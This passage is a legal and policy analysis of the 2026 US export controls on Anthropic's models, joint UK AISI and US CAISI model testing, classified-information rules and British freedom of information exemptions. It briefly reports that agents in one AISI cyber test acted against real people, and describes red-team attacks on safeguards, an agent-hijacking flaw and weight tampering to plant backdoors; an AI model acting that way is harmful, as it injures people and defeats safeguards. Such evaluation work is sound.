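Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

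Neither ground fits the letter well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. The department could argue that an intelligence officer in Moscow might use somebody else's account, but Rozenshtein points out that the ban would then depend on Anthropic's safeguards being inadequate, which was the fact in dispute. As for the statute, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process it prescribes for identifying emerging technologies. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had judged them by the same standard.

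A more basic doubt is whether anything had left the country. When a user abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, the weights stay on the developer's servers. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. That January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. The bill would seem unnecessary if the law already covered remote access, though Congress sometimes legislates just to settle a doubt.

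The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. If enough answers can reproduce the model, then providing answers starts to look like releasing it. Harvard Law Review responds with the example of object code. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously and imperfectly work back from it to the source code. The strength of this analogy depends on how laborious distillation turns out to be.

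Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology. A working attack on a power company's software might count, because it is information someone needs to build or use a controlled item. But that theory would support controlling dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's letter named the models.

Legion LegalTech, a start-up whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had time to decide the case.

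### How the ban ended

Britain had asked for an exemption. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was due to meet President Trump at the G7 summit in France, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated they were more likely to relax the controls for everybody than for one ally.

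American organisations regained access first. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, about a hundred by Quartz's count, and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Lutnick wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

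On 30 June the department removed the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. SC Media UK reports that Anthropic restored Fable after introducing a system to verify nationality. If so, the company could comply with a future directive by cutting off only foreign nationals, and the government would face fewer complaints from American customers.

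### Whether foreign testers lost access

AISI almost certainly lost access, though none of the accounts names it. It is part of a foreign government, the directive did not exempt allies, and Anthropic had in any case switched the models off for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the clampdown on foreign access affected non-US AI safety institutes. It also reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within days.

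AISI had finished its first round of work before the ban. Anthropic's statement lists it among the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But the ban stopped AISI from testing the model again while the two sides were arguing about whether those safeguards worked, when an independent tester might have been useful. The second letter did not restore its access, since the first approved organisations were all American. From 1 July AISI could use Fable like any other customer. It later disclosed a cyber test in which it had also used Mythos 5, but it is unclear when it had access to that model.

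The directive could also have disrupted testing inside the United States. An American non-profit with a British researcher on staff would have needed a licence before that researcher could use either model.

### Voluntary review, GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to improve relations between the government and the developers. It told agencies to set up a process through which companies could give the government a new model up to 30 days before release. An earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, before companies lobbied against it. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

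A classified threshold determines which models the process covers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, points out that the US government previews models before any other organisation or country, on criteria that outsiders cannot see. In August the administration showed a draft of the detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and said it had no plans to publish it. An allied institute hoping to test a model before release therefore can't look up when it will get access.

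The process did not yet exist when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit the initial release to a small set of government-approved partners. (The cybersecurity office later made the September request about AISI.) Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before launch. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, though company executives said they couldn't share how the White House decided. OpenAI complied but said publicly that this should not become "the long-term default". It released the model on 9 July.

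About a week later, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. According to CNBC's source, the administration would use it to choose the early users of new models, replacing Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The official who denied that the White House approves releases said, in a statement that Quartz reproduces, that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." This is hard to reconcile with what had just happened to GPT-5.6, unless one takes "decisions" very literally.

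The June letter makes these voluntary arrangements harder to refuse. A congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway.

### The same British tester in three places

Suppose a Californian developer wants AISI to test a closed model, and AISI gives the job to a British citizen on its staff.

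A tester in London might start by using the model through an API. On the view the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published before June 2026, this is not an export and needs no licence. The legal position becomes less certain as her access deepens. If the developer also emails her a description of how it trained the model, that description is technology and sending it to London is an export. It needs a licence only if BIS controls that technology for Britain. Readings of the model's internal activity are harder to classify. They leave the country and reveal something about the model's design, but BIS has published no opinion on them.

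If the developer sends her the weights, it has certainly made an export. It may not need a licence, because the control list has had no working entry for weights since May 2025, and unlisted items can normally go to Britain without one. American law would still apply to the weights in London, however. Passing a copy to testers in Paris would be a re-export, and letting an Australian colleague in London study it could be a "deemed re-export". If BIS later restricted the weights, AISI might need American permission to share them even within its own building.

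If she flies to California and only types prompts at a terminal there, her legal position is much the same as it was in London. If the engineers show her the source code or let her work directly with the weights, they probably make a deemed export to Britain. BIS goes by her most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so if she was born in Iran and later became British, it would treat the release as an export to Britain. If she held an American green card, there would be no export.

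If the department's reading of "export" is right, the developer would need a licence in all three cases under a letter like the one of 12 June. The regulations give the government up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president. A developer that planned to give AISI a month with the model before release would have to delay the release or go ahead without AISI.

An exception for cooperating governments seems at first sight to fit AISI well. It lets companies send many controlled items without a licence to those governments' agencies, including Britain's, for official use in their own territory. AISI qualifies because it is part of a government department, while a private British evaluator would not. The exception could cover weights sent to London if BIS put weights back on the control list and did not exclude them from the exception. It fits the visit to California less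 well, because the visitor would be using the technology in the United States.

The government exception would probably not have helped AISI in June. The military-intelligence regulation that Lutnick cited has its own short list of exceptions, which appears to keep the government exception only for the US government's own agencies and staff. He also demanded an "individually-validated license", which means permission for a specific export. For AISI to keep its access during a similar ban, the department would have to name it in the letter or grant a licence.

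### The security case against handing over weights

American officials and developers have a reason for caution that doesn't depend on protectionism, which is that every additional holder of the weights is another place from which someone can steal them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. The study, also from the Royal United Services Institute, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Its main product is a matrix that sets types of access against types of harm. These are some of its ratings:

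| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use as a weapon | Accidental exposure | Access outlasting the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals, including weights | High | Medium | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

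A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that it is likely. Someone who can read the weights can copy them exactly, while the ability to change them lets an attacker remove the safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects later users. Hurel and colleagues judge the ability to change weights the riskiest form of access. API access is among the least risky overall, though a patient attacker could still use it for distillation.

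The most relevant of their examples is the leak of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. Most of their other cases involve criminals, commercial rivals or careless contractors rather than evaluators. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that the ratings are only indicative.

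Google supported the study and has an interest in how much access outsiders get. Even so, the study recommends safeguards rather than keeping testers out: vetting staff, using credentials that expire automatically, destroying data after the test, and using sealed computing environments where testers can work with the weights but not take them away. It also says that full access to a model's internals probably gives the most accurate assessment of its risks.

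The study's ratings do not cover testing by government regulators, so they need some adjustment for AISI. A government institute holding several companies' weights would be an unusually attractive target for foreign spies. But it also has vetted staff and secure premises that a small non-profit could not afford, and secrecy rules that bind its employees. On balance, the study favours having the tester work where the weights are held. If the sealed environment is in the United States, this also avoids sending the weights abroad, though the tester may still need a licence to see them.

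### China's draft controls

China has proposed a different boundary. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access to it through a website, an app or an API. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers.

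For a user abroad, this is close to how most American lawyers read US law before June 2026. An AISI tester could use a restricted Chinese model from London without an export licence, but the developer would need one to install the model in a British data centre. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

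The Chinese draft is stricter than American law on new open models. An American developer can publish its weights without asking BIS, but the Chinese draft would require a licence for open-source exports of restricted technology, though through a simplified procedure. AISI has tested Chinese models mostly by downloading them. If Beijing refused a licence for the next one, AISI could not examine its weights, though it could still use the model through an API if the developer offered one.

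## Classified threat information in joint US and UK testing

Secrecy law can limit who takes part in a test, even when the developer agrees and no export rule prevents it. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test some models together, partly to find out whether a model can supply weapons or hacking knowledge that their governments keep secret. Governments wrote the rules on sharing such knowledge long before AI, mostly for nuclear weapons and intelligence.

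### Why a test may need secrets

A tester has to know the right answer to mark a model's answer. If a model explains how to shape the core of a nuclear bomb, an ordinary physicist can say whether the explanation is plausible, but only someone from a weapons laboratory may be able to say whether the bomb would work. The question can be as sensitive as the answer, because asking about a particular obstacle reveals that it matters.

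When the British government set up AISI, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because these require very sensitive knowledge. This is nearly true for nuclear weapons, because a private American evaluator cannot lawfully hold design data without the government's permission. It is less true for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry is in journals, and a private laboratory can use it to write hard test questions, though governments can add what they know about old weapons programmes and what terrorists have recently tried. A private firm can also build a realistic computer network and let a model attack it, but it won't know which unpublished software flaws a foreign intelligence service is using.

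Testers keep many unclassified questions private because a published question may end up in the training data of the next model, which can then answer from memory.

### Clearances and markings

Under Executive Order 13526, the main American rule on classified information, a person can see classified information only if an agency has cleared them after a background check, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they have a "need to know" the information for their work. A CAISI engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore can't read nuclear files that their work doesn't require. Britain also combines vetting with need to know. Its Security Check covers regular work with Secret material, and the more intrusive Developed Vetting covers Top Secret.

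Neither country's clearance automatically works in the other. The United States generally clears only its own citizens, so a British tester can see American classified information only if her government confirms that it has vetted her and the United States agrees to release the information to Britain. American agencies record that decision in the document's marking. "NOFORN" excludes all foreign nationals, however well vetted, while "REL TO USA, GBR" allows release to the British. If a CAISI official holds a NOFORN report on Chinese hacking, he can't show it to an AISI colleague. He has to ask the agency that wrote it to change the marking or produce a version she can read.

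Two agreements cover most of what the governments exchange. Under the General Security Agreement of 1961, each government must protect the other's secrets to an equivalent standard and not pass them to a third country without consent, but neither has to hand over any particular document. The UKUSA agreement of 1946, between the predecessors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, makes exchange the default for intercepted communications. The governments probably share most of their secret information about cyberattacks under the UKUSA agreement.

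### The special rules for nuclear weapons

American law treats nuclear weapons data differently from other secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" no matter who produced it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author said he had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

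Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data could cover an answer that a chatbot works out from public physics, as soon as the answer appears on the screen. No court seems to have decided whether it does. But a company that thoroughly tests its model for bomb-making knowledge risks producing a secret it has no right to hold, which is a good reason to involve the government.

Sending this data abroad also requires special authority. The U.S. Code lets the president authorise its exchange with other nations on subjects such as civilian reactors. That cooperation excludes weapon design, but Congress created a separate route for weapons in 1958. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*, a 1946 law had restricted sharing even with Britain, which had worked on the wartime bomb. President Eisenhower promised Harold Macmillan in October 1957 that he would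 ask for a change.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls the 1958 agreement the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has with any country, and lists three missions: atomic weapons, naval propulsion and nuclear threat reduction. A 2024 amendment extended the whole agreement indefinitely. The amended text, published by the UK government (2024), covers atomic information, related classified information, sensitive unclassified information and export-controlled technology. Testing a chatbot for bomb-making knowledge would fit most naturally under threat reduction, though neither government appears to have said publicly that it uses the agreement this way.

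The U.S. Code lets the energy department and the director of national intelligence jointly remove some intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes from the Restricted Data category, which makes it easier to share. The United States might therefore be able to give Britain a test question based on intelligence about a foreign enrichment plant under the ordinary rules for sharing classified information.

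### The joint tests of 2024

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum on AI testing in April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the two countries' AI safety institutes would align their scientific methods and planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. A memorandum can't override secrecy law, so the institutes still had to share any classified material under the older agreements.

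The institutes soon went beyond the plan and tested two unreleased models. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, got access through memoranda it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which covered major new models before and after release (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The UK's AISI had its own arrangements with the companies.

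The first model tested was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe separate tests in four areas, which were biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. US AISI tested biology with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions. With suitable software tools, the model beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial results before the release, and warned readers not to treat the report as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release.

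The joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the American side drew on experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for cyber, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for biology. AISI again withheld its biology findings.

The published cyber results show why it helps to have two testers. On 40 public challenges chosen by the US testers, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. The UK's AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and o1 solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, against 46% for the best comparison model. The version they tested had trouble using software tools, and small differences may be noise, but anyone who read only one set of results would have thought the ranking more settled than it was.

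Neither report has a section on nuclear or chemical weapons. The agencies' experts may have drawn on classified knowledge, but the published American results in biology and cyber come from publicly available questions.

### Joint testing in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institutes spent more time attacking safeguards. Anthropic let both of them test its filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and gave them internal documents, live readings from the filters and unprotected versions of the models. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that one of their attacks led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching them. It credits the government testers' expertise in intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, though a skilled outsider without a clearance could probably have found most of the flaws it describes.

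The institutes seem to have divided the OpenAI testing between them. CyberScoop reports that AISI spent May to August testing GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for biological misuse. CAISI found a chain of flaws in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take over another user's agent about half the time. NIST (2025), however, says CAISI completed its evaluations in partnership with AISI.

CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements allow testing in classified environments and let experts from across the US government take part (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Microsoft also agreed to testing by AISI (IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*).

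The institutes' latest published joint test, from July 2026, assessed Kimi K3, an already public model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers ran the closed American models with safeguards switched off, so the developers had evidently given the testers more access than ordinary customers get.

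Joint work has since become harder to see. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In the UK, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Neither institute has published a joint test since the White House reportedly dropped its September request about AISI.

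The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also gives the NSA a larger role. The order's secret threshold is based on a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, and developers see the assessments "as appropriate". AISI could see the benchmark only if the United States released it to Britain, and the NSA's usual British partner is GCHQ. If cyber testing moves into the NSA-GCHQ channel, Britain might learn as much as before while AISI learns less.

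### One secret question

A physicist at an American weapons laboratory might write a question to test whether a model would catch a mistake that amateur bomb designers tend to make. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the energy department that maintains American warheads, would own the question. Both the question and its answer would be Restricted Data.

A tester at CAISI can receive the question only if he has a clearance that covers nuclear weapons data and the NNSA accepts that he needs the question for his work. Further conditions apply to a colleague at AISI. Britain must have vetted her and authorised her to see atomic information, and the United States must agree to release the question to Britain under the 1958 agreement, for a purpose the agreement covers. If the United States refuses, AISI can still take part in the rest of the test.

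Neither the US nor the UK tester can send a question containing a nuclear secret through the developer's ordinary API, because it would go to a commercial data centre and might be stored in logs that uncleared engineers can read. The model has to run on computers that a government security official has approved for such information, and the developer has to agree to install it there. If the computers are in Britain, installing the model also means exporting its weights, which may need a licence.

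If the model breaks down during testing, the company may have to send an engineer. That engineer must have a security clearance and a need to know, or work without seeing the test questions. AI companies employ many foreign researchers whom the United States would not normally clear, so the person who best understands the model may be unable to get a clearance.

If the model catches the mistake, the testers count that as a failure. A cleared employee might be allowed to read the exchange but can't describe it to the colleagues who train the model. The NNSA can tell those colleagues only what it is prepared to release, which might be a broad subject to block or just the fact that the model did worse than it should have. Even a list of failed topics could reveal too much, since it would show a weapon-builder what to ask about.

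Anthropic and the NNSA have partly worked around this. The NNSA began assessing Claude in April 2024, and its staff spent a year attacking the models in a secure environment. It then wrote a list, at a classification level Anthropic's staff could see, of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations or medicine. Anthropic and the NNSA used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. They could not test it on secret questions, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, so they generated hundreds of artificial ones from examples the NNSA supplied. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous conversations in this set and flagged none of the harmless ones.

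In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second check of related conversations then cleared. More seriously, the artificial test covers only dangers the NNSA was willing to hint at. If the most worrying question is too secret to appear on the list even indirectly, the developer can't know whether its classifier would catch it. Still, the NNSA could ask that question itself in a secure room, and tell Anthropic to keep working if the classifier missed it.

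### Countries without an agreement

Britain can't pass a classified test question to a third country without American consent, because it received the question on that condition. Even Australia, one of the closest US allies, needed its own agreement before it could receive Restricted Data on submarine reactors under the AUKUS pact. The obstacle is greater for weapon design, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, and a set of hard questions with correct answers could amount to such help.

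Outside the nuclear field, the EU and many more countries, including Japan and South Korea, have general agreements with the United States on protecting classified information. These agreements allow sharing but don't require it. The testing body still needs vetted staff and approved computers, and a new institute staffed mostly by academics may have neither.

A country without access to US or British classified information can still test with what its own agencies know. France could write a demanding nuclear test on its own, but a state that never had a weapons programme could not. Such a country can also join tests that involve no secrets. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes one, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore in November 2024, as a proof of concept for international testing.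 The exercise covered subjects such as general academic knowledge and performance in several languages. For the gravest dangers, the US or British government may tell a third country only that the model passed.

### Findings nobody outside can check

The public is in much the same position. AISI withheld its biology findings in both 2024 tests, so readers can't tell whether it found nothing or something alarming. One defence is that if AISI published only reassuring results, readers could infer that the withheld ones were alarming. But the public then has to trust that AISI is competent, and freedom of information law exempts much of the material that might show whether it is.

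Critics of the American arrangements worry about both error and political pressure. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The Associated Press (AP) reports that CAISI's staff now informally report to a White House office, and some critics fear this could alter or mute their findings to suit the industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president might bring more money to CAISI, which gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

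Liu's remedy is to bring in research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. They could check the benchmark without publishing it. This would probably catch technical errors, but it would do less about political pressure, because the Defense Department sponsors these centres and also includes the NSA.

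## Trade secrets held by government testers and freedom of information law

A developer that lets AISI test an unreleased model gives a government department information that rival developers would pay for. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone in the world, including those rivals, can ask the department for it. The Act has exemptions for most of what developers worry about, but several require officials to weigh the public interest case by case, so AISI can't promise a company complete secrecy.

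### What each side keeps from the other

Before launch, a model's abilities may be its developer's most valuable secret. A rival or investor who knew the model's test scores and release date could change their plans. Testers also learn how the safeguards work. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American testers details of their safeguards and some non-public tools, as Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Every successful attack the testers find is also a secret, and disclosing it before the company fixes the weakness could hurt the public as well as the company.

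British law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that gave AISI a model without confidentiality terms might fail the last condition, so its lawyers have good reason to insist on them.

AISI mainly wants to protect its test questions, since a developer that had them could train its next model to give harmless answers only to those questions. Questions sent through an API may end up in the developer's logs, so AISI needs a promise that the developer will not study them.

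In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that large developers were pressing AISI to explain which tests it was running, how long they would take and how it would report problems. AISI said the same month that it kept the details of its methods confidential, because revealing them could let someone manipulate the tests.

The best-documented dispute over test questions involves a private group, Epoch AI, which wrote a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI then turned out to have access to most of the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who contributed. It withheld some problems from OpenAI to check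 the company's results.

### Terms that nobody has published

Any detailed confidentiality terms are probably in separate agreements rather than in the three non-binding British memoranda, and the British government does not appear to have published them. NIST, which houses CAISI, also announced its agreements with developers without publishing the text. Outsiders therefore don't know who owns the test results, whether a developer can remove a passage from a report, or with whom the testers may share what they learn.

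Copyright in a report by British civil servants belongs to the Crown unless the parties agree otherwise, while a report by American federal employees has no copyright in the United States. By default, the developer keeps its rights in the model. Copyright protects the wording of a report but not the facts in it, so whether AISI could publish its findings would depend more on a confidentiality clause than on who owns the report.

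Private evaluators have said a little more about review before publication. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and said this was not true of its other published reports. AISI has made no similar general statement. Readers would trust a report much less if the company could veto its conclusions than if it could only check the draft for its own secrets.

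AISI says it and its American counterpart agreed in 2024 to exchange research findings, staff and access to models. That agreement doesn't release Britain from its confidentiality promises to companies. AISI would still need a developer's permission to pass on confidential material, either in its original agreement with the developer or later. Developers can mostly avoid this problem by giving both institutes access directly, as Anthropic did in 2025.

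It is also unclear what AISI may tell regulators. If testers found that a model could recite people's medical records, they would presumably want to inform the Information Commissioner, who enforces privacy law. English law sometimes allows a person to break a confidence in the public interest, but an official who did so would be relying on a judge to agree afterwards. It would be much safer to include a clause in the agreement that permits such disclosures.

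The government has been reluctant even to say which models AISI tests. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". The companies often publish this information when they release a model.

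### The British exemptions

Requests for AISI's records now go to the Cabinet Office, the department it is part of. The department normally has 20 working days to say whether it holds the information and either release it or name an exemption. It can refuse under an "absolute" exemption without weighing the public interest, but if the exemption is "qualified", it must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy is stronger.

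| Section of the Act | What it protects | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about GCHQ, MI5, MI6 and other listed security bodies | No |
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 27 | Relations with other states, and information they gave in confidence | Yes |
| 41 | Information from someone else whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence | Not under the Act, but it can be a defence to breach of confidence |
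| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |

Section 41 exempts confidential information only if the department obtained it from someone else. Confidential design documents from OpenAI would qualify. AISI's own scores generally would not, unless they reveal something the company supplied. The agreement between AISI and OpenAI probably wouldn't qualify either. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's contract with the airline Ryanair, a tribunal held that the council had not "obtained" the contract from Ryanair, because the two had made it together.

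AISI's test questions are its own work, so section 41 doesn't protect them. Section 24 would cover the dangerous ones. For the rest, AISI could turn to the qualified exemptions in section 22A, which protects unfinished research intended for publication, or section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs.

AISI has weaker grounds than a regulator for withholding developers' information. Section 44 gives an absolute exemption to information that another law forbids a public body to release, and the laws that give regulators their powers often contain such a ban, as Ofcom's does. AISI has no statute of its own, so it has no ban to cite. If Parliament gave AISI power to demand models, the same law could give developers a firmer guarantee of secrecy than they have now.

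### Requests about AISI and its agreements

No published ruling by the Information Commissioner or a tribunal appears to concern AISI's test results or its agreements with developers. The requests that reached officials asked for either less than this or too much.

In September 2024 someone asked how AISI had chosen the guests for its San Francisco conference and what the conference would cost. DSIT, the science department that then housed AISI, released part of the information within a week in its *Response* (2024). The requester complained that the response was incomplete, and DSIT answered the follow-up ten days later in *Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024).

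Another person asked the government for every current and former agreement with a list of 14 companies and institutes, including Anthropic and Palantir. Officials refused because answering would exceed the cost limit, which for a central government department is £600, or 24 hours of work at the standard rate. A request for one agreement with Anthropic would avoid that limit but would face the exemptions for commercial and confidential information.

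In a third request, the consultancy Valliance asked about the government's memorandum with OpenAI and learned that the science department had "not undertaken any trials" under it. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) treats this as evidence of slow delivery. The headline is easy to misread. The department's reply probably concerned the use of OpenAI's products in public services, since AISI was testing the company's models both before and after the memorandum.

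### One reply, exemption by exemption

DSIT's reasoning is clearest in its *Response* (2025) to a request for records of the technology secretary's meetings with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others. The records were not about AISI, but the department used most of the exemptions that would apply to a test report. It took just over eight weeks to reply and released part of what it held.

The department withheld the Amazon readout under section 21, which exempts information that is already available elsewhere. The exemption is absolute, but it did no harm here because the department supplied the link. AISI could use the same exemption for a finding in one of its published reports.

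It withheld other passages under section 23 because they came from security bodies, and did not have to say more. AISI is not on the Act's list of such bodies, but GCHQ is, so advice from its National Cyber Security Centre about one of AISI's cyber tests would be exempt even if it contained nothing dangerous.

Section 24 required the department to weigh the arguments for and against disclosure. It accepted that disclosure would help the public hold it to account, but said attackers could combine the records with other public information to map the companies' weaknesses, which officials call the mosaic effect. This risk is a strong reason to withhold a working attack on a model's safeguards, but a much weaker reason to withhold the model's average score on a test whose questions stay secret.

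The department used section 27 to withhold information whose release could damage Britain's relations with another country, which it did not name. AISI could use the same section to withhold results it had received from CAISI in confidence. Officials would probably also cite it if someone asked for records of Britain's talks with the White House about the September request.

Section 35 protects the development of government policy. The department argued that officials and companies needed a "safe space" to discuss AI policy, and that publicity could make them less candid. This argument applies poorly to a test report, which is a finding about a product, but it would be stronger if ministers were using the report to draft a law. The department also removed personal data under section 40, and AISI could use the same section to withhold the names of many of its testers.

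Finally, the department relied on the exemption in section 43, arguing that disclosure could reveal how its commercial partners had developed their technologies and that social media platforms shared details trusting it not to publish them. In its published reply, the department did not identify a company or passage at risk. It would need better evidence on appeal. In the Derry case, the tribunal refused to guess whether disclosure would harm Ryanair without evidence from the airline.

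The department did not use section 41, perhaps because officials had written the briefings and readouts themselves. A request for AISI's file on GPT-6 Astra would be different, since the file presumably includes documents from OpenAI. AISI could withhold those documents, any working attacks and any contribution from GCHQ. It would find it harder to justify withholding the test dates, the version tested and whether the safeguards were on.

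### What happens on appeal

A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The closest decision to AISI's work came in June 2026 and concerned a request for the Home Office's evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for asylum applications. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the refusal under sections 35 and 41. The Commissioner has therefore accepted that confidentiality can protect material about a government AI test.

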